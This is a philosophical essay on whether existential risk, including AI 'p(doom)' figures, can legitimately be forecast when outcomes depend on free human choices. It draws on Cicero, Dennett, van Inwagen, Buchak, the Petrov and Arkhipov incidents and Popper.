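# Whether existential risk can be forecast when the outcome depends on human choices

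## Existential risk forecasts and the objection from human choice

An existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other event that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Over the past few decades, philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers have published probabilities for these events. Some cover all causes together, as in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), and others cover a single cause such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or artificial intelligence. Someone's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is nicknamed their "p(doom)". People often quote a p(doom) without saying what counts as doom or what period it covers.

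Critics argue that no probability assigned to an existential catastrophe can be legitimate, because the outcome depends on choices that people have not made yet. This objection from human choice covers several different arguments, some much better than others.

### What the numbers mean

The word "catastrophe" needs careful definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only from the heat death of the universe, so the concern is premature extinction. She also lists outcomes that are about as bad even though people survive: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent, and a change in climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. These cases are awkward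 for forecasters because nobody can verify at the time that an outcome is permanent. If a dictatorship took over the whole world in 2080, an observer in 2081 might say it looked permanent but couldn't know whether it would last.

"Probability" can mean a credence or an objective chance. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. An objective chance is a feature of the world, whatever anyone believes; the usual example is the decay of a radioactive atom. Forecasts of existential catastrophe are credences. Someone who says "10% by 2100" means that they are as confident of a catastrophe before the end of 2100 as they would be of drawing the one black ball from an urn of ten balls without looking. They are not claiming that catastrophes happened in one past century out of ten, that physics fixes the figure, or that nothing can change it.

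Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, object that people who publish such numbers confuse the two kinds of probability. They say that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, ideally uses frequencies from repeated trials, while a survey of AI scientists only collects personal judgements. They are right about the surveys, and a survey average should not be presented as a measurement. But they overstate the theory's reliance on frequencies. In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage developed a version that uses only credences. People also have to rely on credences when they weigh a one-off job offer, because they have no repeated trials to consult.

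An unconditional forecast averages over everything people might do, including what they might do out of worry. A conditional forecast is a probability given that people take a stated course of action, for example "10% by 2100 if no government regulates AI". "10% by 2100" on its own should be unconditional, but many people who quote a p(doom) seem to mean roughly the probability if nobody does much about the risk. They may also mean different time frames. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) notes that the term can refer to AI killing us within 5 to 10 years or within 80 to 200, and he wants people to drop it and describe exactly which future events they mean.

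### How the critics put it

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) imagines an interviewer asking for his probability of doom. He answers that the concept is "badly misleading" because outcomes depend on choices we can make. He argues that some choices would make doom almost inevitable within decades and others would make it extremely unlikely. He was frustrated to hear people at AI companies use the phrase fatalistically, when their own choices can change the result. He calls the concept a "conceptual hazard", meaning that merely using it can lead people into mistakes, and he suspects that it remains in use mainly as marketing.

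Nielsen is not sceptical about the danger, and he makes forecasts himself. In the same notes, he says that humanity will probably build artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) within three decades, "absent a disaster or a major effort at slowdown". This is a conditional forecast of what thousands of people will choose to do, so it would be uncharitable to read him as saying that nobody can forecast choices at all. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues against a related idea, the "techno-determinist view" that humanity will explore the possible technologies in a more or less inevitable way. He argues that the number of possible technologies grows so quickly as exploration continues that almost all of them will never exist, and that ideas and institutions shape which ones people reach.

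The philosopher Seth Lazar also objects to determinism in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, by which he means the belief that one can reliably predict a technology's overall effects from its internal properties alone. He finds this belief in much of the theory of existential risk from AI, where some people hold that superintelligence will end human life whatever the state of the world when it arrives, unless somebody makes a profound discovery first. He compares this to earlier forecasts that went wrong in the same way. Writers concluded that recommendation algorithms would trap people in echo chambers because they conceivably could, and some people expected language models to destroy democratic institutions on their own because they could produce endless synthetic text.

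Lazar proposes replacing "unconditional all-things-considered predictions" with conditional questions. Progress on AI agents that carry out complex tasks without supervision might stall for years, or the agents might come to use a computer about as well as a competent person, or they might surpass people at everything. He is less interested in which of these is most likely than in how each would affect society, given current institutions.

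The charge of determinism is fair against anyone who reasons directly from the machine to the outcome. It doesn't fit a proper unconditional forecast well, because such a forecast accounts for human choices, including the probability that governments will intervene. Loi and colleagues object to an earlier step. They argue that people who debate how to align a superintelligence with human values take its arrival as given, when it could be a policy outcome like any other, to promote or avoid. This is a good objection to treating the arrival as certain, but a forecaster can avoid doing so by giving it a probability below 1.

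Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, is more worried about how forecasts affect their readers. Jessica interviewed her for the Reboot podcast in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, soon after the release of *AI 2027*. That 2025 scenario describes the arrival of superintelligence and has two endings, one wonderful and one fatal for everyone. Huang prefers to see the future as "constructed rather than predicted". She thinks a smooth story from authors with forecasting credentials makes the events look inevitable, and that the authors should have marked the places where somebody could act. As Huang reports it, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, replied that they did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy, doubted that they had so much influence, and would publish policy recommendations later. Huang thinks he probably underrates his influence.

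Some of Huang's other complaints are themselves forecasts of human decisions. She argues that employers will not replace people en masse as soon as research suggests that AI has reached a certain level, and that safety researchers who are terrified of misaligned AI would not hand their own work over to it without sufficient checks. Whether or not she is right, she is assuming that some predictions of what people will decide are better than others.

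### The argument in premises

Stripped down, the objection runs like this:

1. Whether an existential catastrophe happens depends on human choices.
2. Nobody can legitimately give a probability to an outcome that depends on choices not yet made.
3. So no forecast of existential catastrophe is legitimate.

People want the objection to justify dismissing the forecasts without examining how they were made. This is the version that would do so, though none of the critics above puts it this bluntly. Its conclusion does follow from its premises.

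Premise 1 is hard to deny for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens, since somebody has to build or release them. It is weaker for asteroids and supervolcanoes, which people don't cause. Scientists can estimate how often large impacts and eruptions happen from craters and old deposits, and human choices affect only the response, such as whether anyone deflects the asteroid or has stored enough food. So even if the objection succeeds, it would not apply equally to every forecast of existential risk. Taken strictly, premise 2 would rule out asteroid forecasts as well, because deflection is a choice, and this suggests that the premise is too strong.

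### What premise 2 could mean

Nearly everything turns on premise 2, and people accept it for at least five different reasons.

The most radical version of the objection is metaphysical. It holds that if a choice is really free, nothing about the world determines it in advance or even gives it a probability such as 60%, so a forecaster has no number to get right or wrong. But this is a claim about objective chance, and the forecasts are credences, or degrees of belief. Anyone who relies on the objection still has to show that if the world contains no such chance, nobody may have a degree of belief about the choice.

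Other people base the objection on future knowledge. People's choices in 2060 will depend on what they know then, and nobody can say today what that will be without already knowing it. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen raises a related worry that any path to catastrophe we can describe in detail is, for that reason, one that doesn't require superhuman intelligence. His 2026 talk opens with Castle Bravo, the 1954 American thermonuclear test. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because they wrongly believed that one of its two lithium isotopes would stay inert. That error came from ignorance of physics, not free will. But the ignorance was not total, since physicists had correctly calculated in 1946 that a thermonuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

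A chief executive deciding whether to release a dangerous system cannot make that decision by estimating how likely she is to release it. While she deliberates, she has to treat both options as open. This fits Nielsen's irritation with AI company staff, who talk about their own decisions as if they were the weather. But if this is the reason behind premise 2, the premise restricts very few people. Someone with no say in the decision can still estimate what the executive will do, and for nearly everyone who reads a p(doom), other people make nearly all the choices that matter.

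Publishing a forecast can also change the thing it is about. Nielsen calls one form of this a persuasion paradox: a strong enough argument that catastrophe is coming will probably make people act in ways that avert it. Had someone around 1940 publicised a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, he says, countries would have been much less likely to develop them. Lazar, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, offers a case that he thinks really happened. Researchers warned that machine-learning systems would discriminate against minorities and proposed ways of mitigating it, and the harm so far has been less severe than their papers might have led one to fear. (That the warnings caused the difference is his reading of events. He does not measure it.)

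A forecast can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. Huang's example is venture capital, where hype about a product attracts money, which then makes the product win. Jessica contrasts this with predictions about the choice of a new pope, which she thinks had no effect on the outcome. Forecasts of existential catastrophe lie somewhere between these extremes, and it's not obvious where. In every version of the problem, the difficulty arises only when the forecaster makes the forecast public.

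Finally, some people mean that a single number hides how much the risk depends on what we choose. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complains that people treat the figure as a fact of nature, like the Planck constant, when it might be a lot lower under effective global regulation than if we do nothing. This is probably what Nielsen and Lazar mainly have in mind. It is also the mildest of the five objections, because people who make it accept that there is a meaningful average across the options and want to see what went into it.

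These objections all differ from the complaint that the numbers are inaccurate. Lazar makes that complaint separately, writing that our ability to predict complex social phenomena is "on the whole, not great", and Loi and colleagues make it under the heading of false precision. The complaint is serious, but it is a matter of degree and evidence can settle it. If a forecaster had an excellent thirty-year record on elections, wars and treaties, the complaint would lose most of its force against her. Someone who holds that free choices have no probabilities would have no reason to change their mind, though they would need to explain her record. Forecasts can also be poor when no human choice is involved, as with attempts to predict the date of an earthquake.

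### The parity reply

Defenders of these forecasts usually compare them to forecasts about wars and epidemics. People ask whether their side will win a war or whether a new virus will overwhelm the hospitals, even though both outcomes depend enormously on choices, such as when to mobilise, whether to sue for peace, whether to close schools and whether to stay at home with a cough. Hardly anyone objects that an epidemiologist's forecast is illegitimate because the public hasn't decided how to behave. If premise 2 rules out p(doom), it also rules out the epidemiologist's forecast.

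This is a good reply to premise 2 as a blanket rule. A critic could consistently reject forecasts of wars and epidemics too, though few people will want to, or could look for a relevant difference between those forecasts and forecasts of existential catastrophe. One difference is that wars and epidemics have happened many times and an existential catastrophe never has, so there is no track record to start from. This belongs with the worry about accuracy, because it has nothing to do with choice (an asteroid has never ended humanity either). Another difference is that a war can end in many different settlements, whereas talk of doom reduces the whole future to two outcomes. That looks like a reason to define the outcomes better. A more promising difference is that some of the people who quote a p(doom) work at the companies making the decisions, whereas few people who follow a war in the news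 have a part in the decisions about it.

So the comparison shifts the burden of proof to the critic, who now has to say which difference matters and why. But it does not show which of the five reasons behind premise 2 is mistaken, and some of them also apply to war and public health. A frightening projection of hospital admissions can keep people at home and so turn out to be wrong. A general can't find out whether he will attack by looking up the odds that he will. A headline giving a 40% chance of overflowing wards leaves out what would happen if the schools closed. People evidently cope with these difficulties in war and public health, which suggests that the difficulties are manageable. But this doesn't explain how people manage them or whether the same methods would work for existential risk.

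### A worked example

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Suppose humanity will take exactly one of three courses with AI. In a race, the companies that build the most capable AI systems push ahead as fast as they can. Under cautious development, they go more slowly, with enforced safety checks. Under a halt, they stop. A forecaster estimates the probability of each course, and then the probability of catastrophe if humanity takes that course.

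| Course | Probability of the course | Probability of catastrophe given the course | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| Cautious development | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Halt | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.136 |

The unconditional forecast is the sum of the products, 0.136. We can add them because of the law of total probability. If the courses don't overlap and together cover every possibility, the probability of an outcome is the average of its probabilities on each course, weighted by how likely each course is.

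P(catastrophe) = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.136

Suppose the forecaster becomes more optimistic about how people will behave, and changes the probabilities of the three courses to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The total becomes 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.068, exactly half of what it was, although her estimates of how dangerous each course would be have not changed.

A second forecaster can also reach 0.068 by keeping the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three courses but judging each course to be half as dangerous as the table says. Both forecasters would report a p(doom) of 6.8%. If they then learned that a race was certain, the first should move to 0.20 and the second to 0.10. This is what people mean when they say that the single number hides the choice. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing the table.

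The objection from human choice applies to the first set of numbers, the probabilities of the courses themselves. Critics mostly don't dispute the conditional figures, and Lazar recommends asking conditional questions. But the two sets can't be fully separated, because a race would contain thousands of smaller choices, such as whether an engineer reports a failed safety test, and the 0.20 already averages over those. Anyone who thinks that free choices never have probabilities will have trouble accepting the 0.20 as well.

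A forecaster who refuses to fill in the first set can still say that the unconditional probability lies between 0.01 and 0.20, because a weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the figures it averages. When that range is narrow, she loses little precision by refusing. Nielsen's range, from extremely unlikely to almost inevitable, is about as wide as possible. In the extreme case where the right choices make catastrophe impossible and the wrong ones make it certain, the unconditional probability of catastrophe equals the probability that people choose wrongly, so a p(doom) is a forecast only of human behaviour.

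## Whether free choices can have probabilities

Forecasts of existential catastrophe are largely forecasts of what people will choose, and some people suspect that this conflicts with free will. Even if our choices have probabilities, trying to change the outcome can still be worthwhile. The common worry that it would be pointless is a form of fatalism, the belief that things will turn out the same way whatever anyone does, and ancient philosophers worked out what is wrong with it. A stronger objection is that a free choice has no probability at all, which may well be true if "probability" means objective chance.

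### The Idle Argument

Cicero gives the classic statement of fatalism in *De Fato* (*On Fate*), written in 44 BC, which the Logic Museum website reproduces in Latin and English. His example is a sick person wondering whether to call a doctor.

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
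3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Greek philosophers named this the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero adds that you can make the same argument without the word "fate" by supposing only that the sentence "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus needed an answer because his school believed that fate settles everything. He replied that many outcomes are fated together with the actions that produce them. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". Likewise, if you are fated to recover by calling the doctor, you are also fated to call. Chrysippus's term for such events is usually translated as "co-fated".

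So premise 1 is false, because "you will recover" does not imply "you will recover whatever you do". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* points out, even if earlier causes have settled that a patient will recover, it can still be true that he will die if he doesn't seek treatment. He needs to know that conditional when he decides whether to call a doctor.

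Chrysippus accepted that some outcomes will happen whatever we do. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a given date, but O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this a bad example because the date depends on what Socrates does. A better example is that Socrates will die some day. Similarly, humanity will go extinct eventually, as Greaves noted, but whether it does so this century depends on what people do.

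A 90% risk of catastrophe does not by itself imply that effort is useless, and people who say "the risk is 90%, so nothing we do matters" are repeating the Idle Argument. Suppose a forecaster thinks that humanity has a 95% probability of taking a reckless course, on which the risk is 94%, and a 5% probability of taking a careful course, on which the risk is 14%. Her overall figure is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90. But she also thinks that changing course would cut the risk from 94% to 14%, so on her view what we do matters enormously. A forecaster who puts the risk at 90% on either course, by contrast, has grounds for saying that the choice between them makes no difference.

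A person with no influence over AI companies or governments can still reasonably say that nothing *she* does will matter much. But that would be just as true if the risk were 10%.

The same mistake can also make people too optimistic. Someone who hears that the risk is only 1% may conclude that nobody needs to work on it, when the forecaster may have said 1% because she expects thousands of people to work on it.

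### Avoiding things in a deterministic world

Chrysippus's reply is about fate, but many people today worry instead about determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of physics, fixes everything that happens later. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Elbow Room* (1984) and *Freedom Evolves* (2003) that determinism would not make the future unavoidable. In Reason's *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview about the later book, he gives the example of a baseball that was going to hit you in the head until you saw it and ducked, and he defines fatalism as "determinism with you left out".

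Dennett also argues that predictability helps us avoid harm. Someone who has to cross a field in a thunderstorm might learn to time the run if the lightning follows a pattern, but can only take their chances if it strikes at random. On this view, a good forecast of a disaster can help people prevent it. Creatures that could anticipate harm did better than those that couldn't, and Dennett thinks this capacity has been evolving for billions of years.

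His more formal argument uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell turns on or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, keeps its state if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off or stays off. The rule and the starting grid determine everything that follows. Yet hobbyists have designed patterns that survive collisions by destroying, deflecting or moving away from whatever would damage them. Dennett concludes that some deterministic worlds contain things that avoid harms. Whatever they avoid was avoidable, he argues, so determinism does not imply that everything is inevitable.

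Helen Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, finds a gap in Dennett's argument. Philosophers who think determinism makes everything inevitable mean everything that actually happens, so they can agree that the collision a pattern avoided was not inevitable, since it never took place. To answer them, Dennett has to say that the collision *could* have happened, and Steward asks in what sense. It could have happened if the starting grid had been slightly different, but not if the grid was exactly as it was, because determinism allows only one future from that grid. In this narrower sense, everything that happens in a deterministic world is still inevitable, and she thinks Dennett has no good reason to forbid people from using the word that way.

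Steward seems right about the word "inevitable", but her narrow sense of it isn't enough for the fatalist. Fatalism requires that our efforts make no difference, and a pattern that dodges a collision survives because it dodges, even though the starting grid determined that it would. So Dennett's critic can keep this sense of "inevitable" and still have no reason to stop trying to prevent a catastrophe.

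### Replaying a free choice

Some people think that our free choices are not determined at all. Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, argued that the cause of a voluntary action is a movement of the mind that is in our own power, and that no chain of earlier causes makes it happen. He concluded that not even the god Apollo could have foretold that Oedipus would kill his father. Before the act, there were no causes in the world for Apollo to inspect. (Carneades was a sceptic who often argued for positions he didn't hold, so he may not have believed this.)

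This early argument resembles the modern objection to forecasting choices, but it applies to certain knowledge, and a forecaster claims much less than certainty. In the *Academica*, Cicero defends the sceptics' practice of acting on what is merely probable. A wise man boarding a ship does not know that he will arrive, but with a good crew, a skilled helmsman and calm weather, he can reasonably expect to. His expectation is partly about what the crew and the helmsman will choose to do.

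Philosophers who believe that free will exists and is incompatible with determinism are called libertarians (the name has nothing to do with politics). They need a person's decision to be undetermined because it is up to her. Randomness is not enough, since if her decision depended on a random event in her brain, she would have no more control over it than over a coin toss.

Peter van Inwagen challenged this combination in a paper of 2000, *Free Will Remains a Mystery*, with what became known as the rollback argument. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing determines what she will do. She lies. Now God returns the universe to exactly the state it was in before her decision and lets events run again, and does this thousands of times. Sometimes Alice lies and sometimes she tells the truth. Suppose she lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first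 10,000. The proportion seems to be settling at about 30%. The argument then takes three steps:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the proportion of lies will almost certainly settle at some number as the replays continue.
2. If it would settle at a number, that number is the objective chance that she lies on any single occasion, including the real one.
3. If her lying has an objective chance, then it is like the toss of a biased coin, and she does not lie freely.

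Most libertarians who have replied deny step 3. They think an act can have a 30% chance of happening and still be free. Anyone who rejects forecasts of free choices therefore needs a less common kind of libertarianism.

Lara Buchak disputes step 1 in *Free Acts and Chance*. Van Inwagen expects the proportion to settle because of the law of large numbers. That law covers repeated trials in which the outcome has the same probability each time. It explains why the proportion of heads approaches a coin's bias, but only because the coin has a bias. If we apply it to Alice, we assume that her lying has a probability, which is what van Inwagen set out to prove.

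Buchak describes a series of replays in which the proportion of lies never settles. Alice lies in the first replay, tells the truth in the next 9, lies in the next 90, tells the truth in the next 900, and so on.

| Replays so far | Lies so far | Proportion of lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 91 | 0.910 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 9,091 | 0.909 |

The proportion keeps swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11 however long God continues. If Alice's choice has no probability, nothing in van Inwagen's story makes such a series even unlikely, and nobody can run the experiment to check.

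Quantum mechanics assigns chances to many events, but Buchak, drawing on the philosopher Alan Hájek, argues that this does not show that free choices have them. The theory gives the probability of each result *if* an experimenter makes a certain measurement, but no probability that she will decide to make it. Buchak notes that Hájek's view is controversial, but she needs only the modest point that physicists have not shown that every human action has a chance.

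She claims that a libertarian can consistently deny that free acts have chances, but she doesn't claim to have proved that they lack them. In *Rolling back the Rollback Argument*, Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020) give libertarians some reason to deny it. They argue that if agents have the kind of control that keeps their free actions from being a matter of chance, those actions cannot also have objective probabilities.

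### What is left if free acts have no chance

Suppose Buchak's libertarian is right, and a president is about to decide freely whether to order a nuclear attack. The chance of catastrophe is 0.8 if she gives the order and 0.1 if she doesn't. The overall chance of catastrophe would be the average of these two numbers, weighted by the chance that she gives the order. Because that chance doesn't exist, the overall chance doesn't exist either.

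This would mean giving up the idea that there is a "true p(doom)" for forecasters to discover. People who argue over whether the real risk is 5% or 50%, as if it were a physical quantity like the mass of a planet, would be arguing about something that doesn't exist.

Forecasters don't need free choices to have intermediate chances, because people can hold sensible credences about things that lack them. If a tossed coin has landed but is still covered, the chance that it is heads is already 0 or 1, yet you should be 50% confident that it is. If determinism is true, then on the usual understanding of chance, every future event also has a chance of 0 or 1, but a 70% forecast of rain would still be legitimate. A determinist and Buchak's libertarian both deny, for opposite reasons, that there is a 0.3 chance that Alice will lie, but either of them can be 30% confident that she will.

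In 1980, the philosopher David Lewis proposed the Principal Principle, a rule that connects the two kinds of probability. Roughly, if you know the chance of an event and nothing else that bears on it, your credence should equal the chance. The rule does not forbid having a credence in an event for which no objective chance exists.

Some credences are clearly better than others even when there is no chance behind them, so a critic would be wrong to dismiss them as mere moods. For one thing, credences should be consistent. Someone who is 60% confident that Alice will lie and also 60% confident that she won't would think it fair to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if she lies and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if she doesn't. Buying both would cost $1.20 and return exactly $1.

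Credences about free choices should also respond to evidence. If you learn that Alice has kept her word for twenty years, even when it was against her interests, you should become less confident that she will lie. If free choices could not be assigned credences, you would have to treat her record as irrelevant, and lending money to an honest friend would be no more reasonable than lending it to a known swindler. David Hume made a similar observation in 1748. He wrote that a man who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon might as well expect it to fly away like a feather as expect to find it there an hour later. We can expect the purse to be taken even though every passer-by is free to leave it alone.

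Some philosophers think that when evidence is thin, your credence should be a range instead of a single number. If you know nothing about Alice, it seems odd to be exactly 37% confident that she will lie, and it may be more honest to say "somewhere between 10% and 80%". Adam Elga argued against this in 2010 with a pair of bets. In the first, you lose $10 if she lies and win $15 if she doesn't. The second reverses those payoffs, so anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But with a range from 10% to 80%, each bet has an expected loss at one end of the range, so it is hard to explain why turning down both would be a mistake. Defenders of ranges answer that a sensible person would consider the bets together, which helps if that person knows both offers are coming.

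A more damaging problem is that people who say their credence about a free choice spans the whole range from 0 to 1 can never learn from evidence. That range includes opinions so firm that no amount of evidence would change them much, so after watching Alice tell the truth for twenty years, these people would still have a credence of 0 to 1.

It seems best to report a range of probabilities to show how much evidence there is, and to settle on a single number when a decision requires one. The width of the range has little to do with whether the outcome is a free choice. You can give a narrow range for whether a close friend will turn up to her own wedding, which is her choice, but you should give a very wide one for the colour of a ball drawn at random from an urn when you don't know how the urn was filled.

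### Regularity in crime, suicide and marriage

All of this assumes that people's past choices are some guide to their future ones. Buchak's swinging series shows that they need not be. Somebody who saw only the first 100 replays would expect lies and then get 900 truths in a row. So whether credences about free choices can be any good is partly an empirical question, and it caused a long dispute in the nineteenth century.

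Immanuel Kant, who believed firmly in free will, observed in his 1784 essay on universal history that it plainly has a great influence on marriages. Yet the annual tables of large countries, he wrote, show that marriages follow laws as constant as those of the weather. We cannot predict the weather on a particular day, but over the years it reliably keeps the rivers flowing and the crops growing.

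Governments then began to publish far more figures. In the 1830s the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet found that French courts tried roughly the same number of people every year, and that murderers used each kind of weapon in similar proportions from year to year. He called this regularity frightening. In 1857 the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle went further, claiming that in a given state of society a certain number of people *must* kill themselves. He treated such regularities as evidence against free will. Ian Hacking, who tells this history in *The Taming of Chance* (1990), calls the resulting worry statistical fatalism. If it is a law that a certain number of people in a district will kill themselves each year, the people there can seem not to be free to refrain.

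Buckle's "must" applies the Idle Argument to a whole population. Taken literally, it would mean that if you talk one person out of suicide, someone else has to die to keep the total the same. The totals are stable because people's circumstances are stable, and they change when those circumstances change. In England and Wales, suicides fell by about a third between 1963 and 1975, while gas suppliers were removing the carbon monoxide from domestic gas. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew, who studied the fall, found that most people who lost access to this method did not turn to another.

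The totals also don't show how each person's decision comes about. Suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 residents give to a certain charity every year. Perhaps each resident has a 10% chance of giving. Perhaps the same 100 people always give and the other 900 never do. Or perhaps each resident decides freely and her decision has no objective probability. Whichever is true, if you meet a resident at random and know nothing else about her, you should be 10% confident that she gave this year. So the statistics can support a credence without showing whether choices have objective probabilities or are free.

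Stable totals still leave Buchak's libertarian with something to explain. If choices have chances, and people mostly choose independently, we should expect stable totals. A libertarian who denies that choices have chances needs another explanation for why the totals of millions of free choices don't fluctuate like the series in the table. She can probably say that people's reasons change slowly. Most people who wanted to marry last year, for example, had similar reasons to those who want to marry this year. But if that explains the stability, forecasters can look at people's reasons and how they are changing.

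### When it comes down to one person

A defender of free will can accept all of this and still object that it doesn't help forecast existential risk, because choices are statistically regular only across large numbers of people and a catastrophe may depend on one person's choice.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the exhausted captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped talk him out of using it. Other veterans have disputed parts of Orlov's story. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computers showed that the United States had launched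 first one missile and then four more. He told his superiors, correctly, that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

No table of annual totals would have told anyone what either man was going to do. But a forecaster would have had other evidence.

A forecaster could start with the reasons the officer would have to doubt the alarm. Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and that ground radar showed nothing. A forecaster who knew beforehand what a typical false alarm would look like, and what the duty officers had learned about American war plans, would have had grounds to expect considerable doubt, though not to be certain. By his own account, Petrov thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even.

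The forecaster could also ask who might be on duty. Petrov said afterwards that his colleagues had purely military training and that, in his place, they might have reported an attack. Suppose ten officers share the shifts equally, and the forecaster judges that three of them would report an attack on evidence like this. If she doesn't know who will be on duty, her credence that the officer reports an attack should be 0.3. She is now uncertain about which of the ten it will be, rather than about what one unknown person will do, and she can use a roster or a training manual as evidence.

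The rules each officer worked under also make it less clear that either outcome rested on one man. Petrov could not launch anything. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him and decide to retaliate. If three people must each agree to a launch, and each would agree with probability 0.5 independently of the others, the probability that all three agree is 0.125. In a hot, damaged submarine with no radio contact, their decisions would not be independent, since the same explosions would frighten all of them, so the probability should be somewhere between 0.125 and 0.5.

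Forecasters can also use the record of earlier crises. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a crude way to learn from a run of cases that all went the same way. If something has never happened in *n* similar trials, the rule gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that it happens in the next. After two cases in which an officer held back, the probability that the next one doesn't is 1/4, and after twenty it is 1/22, or about 5%. With so few cases, the answer depends heavily on which ones you count as similar and on your prior beliefs, so this is where a range is most appropriate. The record is also biased towards good endings, because if Arkhipov or Petrov had chosen differently, there might be nobody left to study the case.

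Finally, a forecast of nuclear war over several decades usually covers many decisions, made by whoever is on duty at each alarm, and this restores some of the benefit of large numbers. Suppose there will be ten serious false alarms in the next fifty years, and that each has the same probability, independent of the others, of leading to nuclear war. If that probability is 1%, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If it is 5%, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A forecaster's uncertainty about how a frightened officer would behave therefore leads to a range of about 10% to 40%. If better satellites cut the number of false alarms to five, the range would fall to about 5% to 23%, even if the forecaster had learned nothing new about the officers.

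## Whether unforeseeable knowledge rules out forecasts

A forecaster predicting what an officer at an early-warning centre will do knows what missiles and satellites are. But over several decades, people will also act on discoveries that nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that this makes the course of history unpredictable, and some of the fiercest critics of existential risk forecasts rely on his argument.

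### Popper's argument

Popper gave the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). "Historicism" was his name for the view that social scientists should aim to predict history, and can do so by finding the laws or trends behind it. The machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, reprints the passage. Its core has three steps:

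1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can tell us how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of human history.

Popper was writing against people who thought they knew where history was heading, especially Marxists. He had briefly been a Marxist himself, and he later told an interviewer that the belief that communism was certain to come was a trap, because it implied that anyone who resisted communism shared the blame for the deaths that resistance would cause.

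His quick defence of step 2 is that we cannot know today what we will only find out tomorrow. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. If somebody in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

Popper did not consider this a proof. He published one in *The Open Universe* (1982) and credited the technique to Alan Turing. Suppose a computer will finish a calculation on Friday, and we ask it on Monday to predict the answer. It has to do the calculation to find out. If it finishes by Monday, the answer is no longer a future result, and if it doesn't, the prediction comes too late. Popper concluded that no predictor, whether a scientist or a machine, can scientifically predict its own future results. He applied the same reasoning to a whole society of predictors,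 so having one scientist predict another's discoveries doesn't avoid the problem.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. Popper counts something as future knowledge only if we don't have it now, so step 2 doesn't show that there will be any future knowledge. The objection is correct, but it doesn't help forecasters much, because nearly everyone expects people to keep discovering things.

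The same article mentions a more useful reply in passing. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. They foresaw that somebody would solve the problem, but not how. Similarly, if you play chess against a grandmaster, you can't predict her moves unless you are as good as she is, but you can still be 99% confident that she will beat you. Popper's proof is about predicting the moves, so it doesn't rule out forecasting the result.

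Step 3 also claims too much. If new knowledge influences history, we can't predict the parts of history that depend on it, but there may be other parts that don't. Popper said so himself. He allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, such as economists make, and he limited his refutation to historical developments so far as new knowledge affects them. (He also thought that social scientists could explain what people do from the logic of their situation.)

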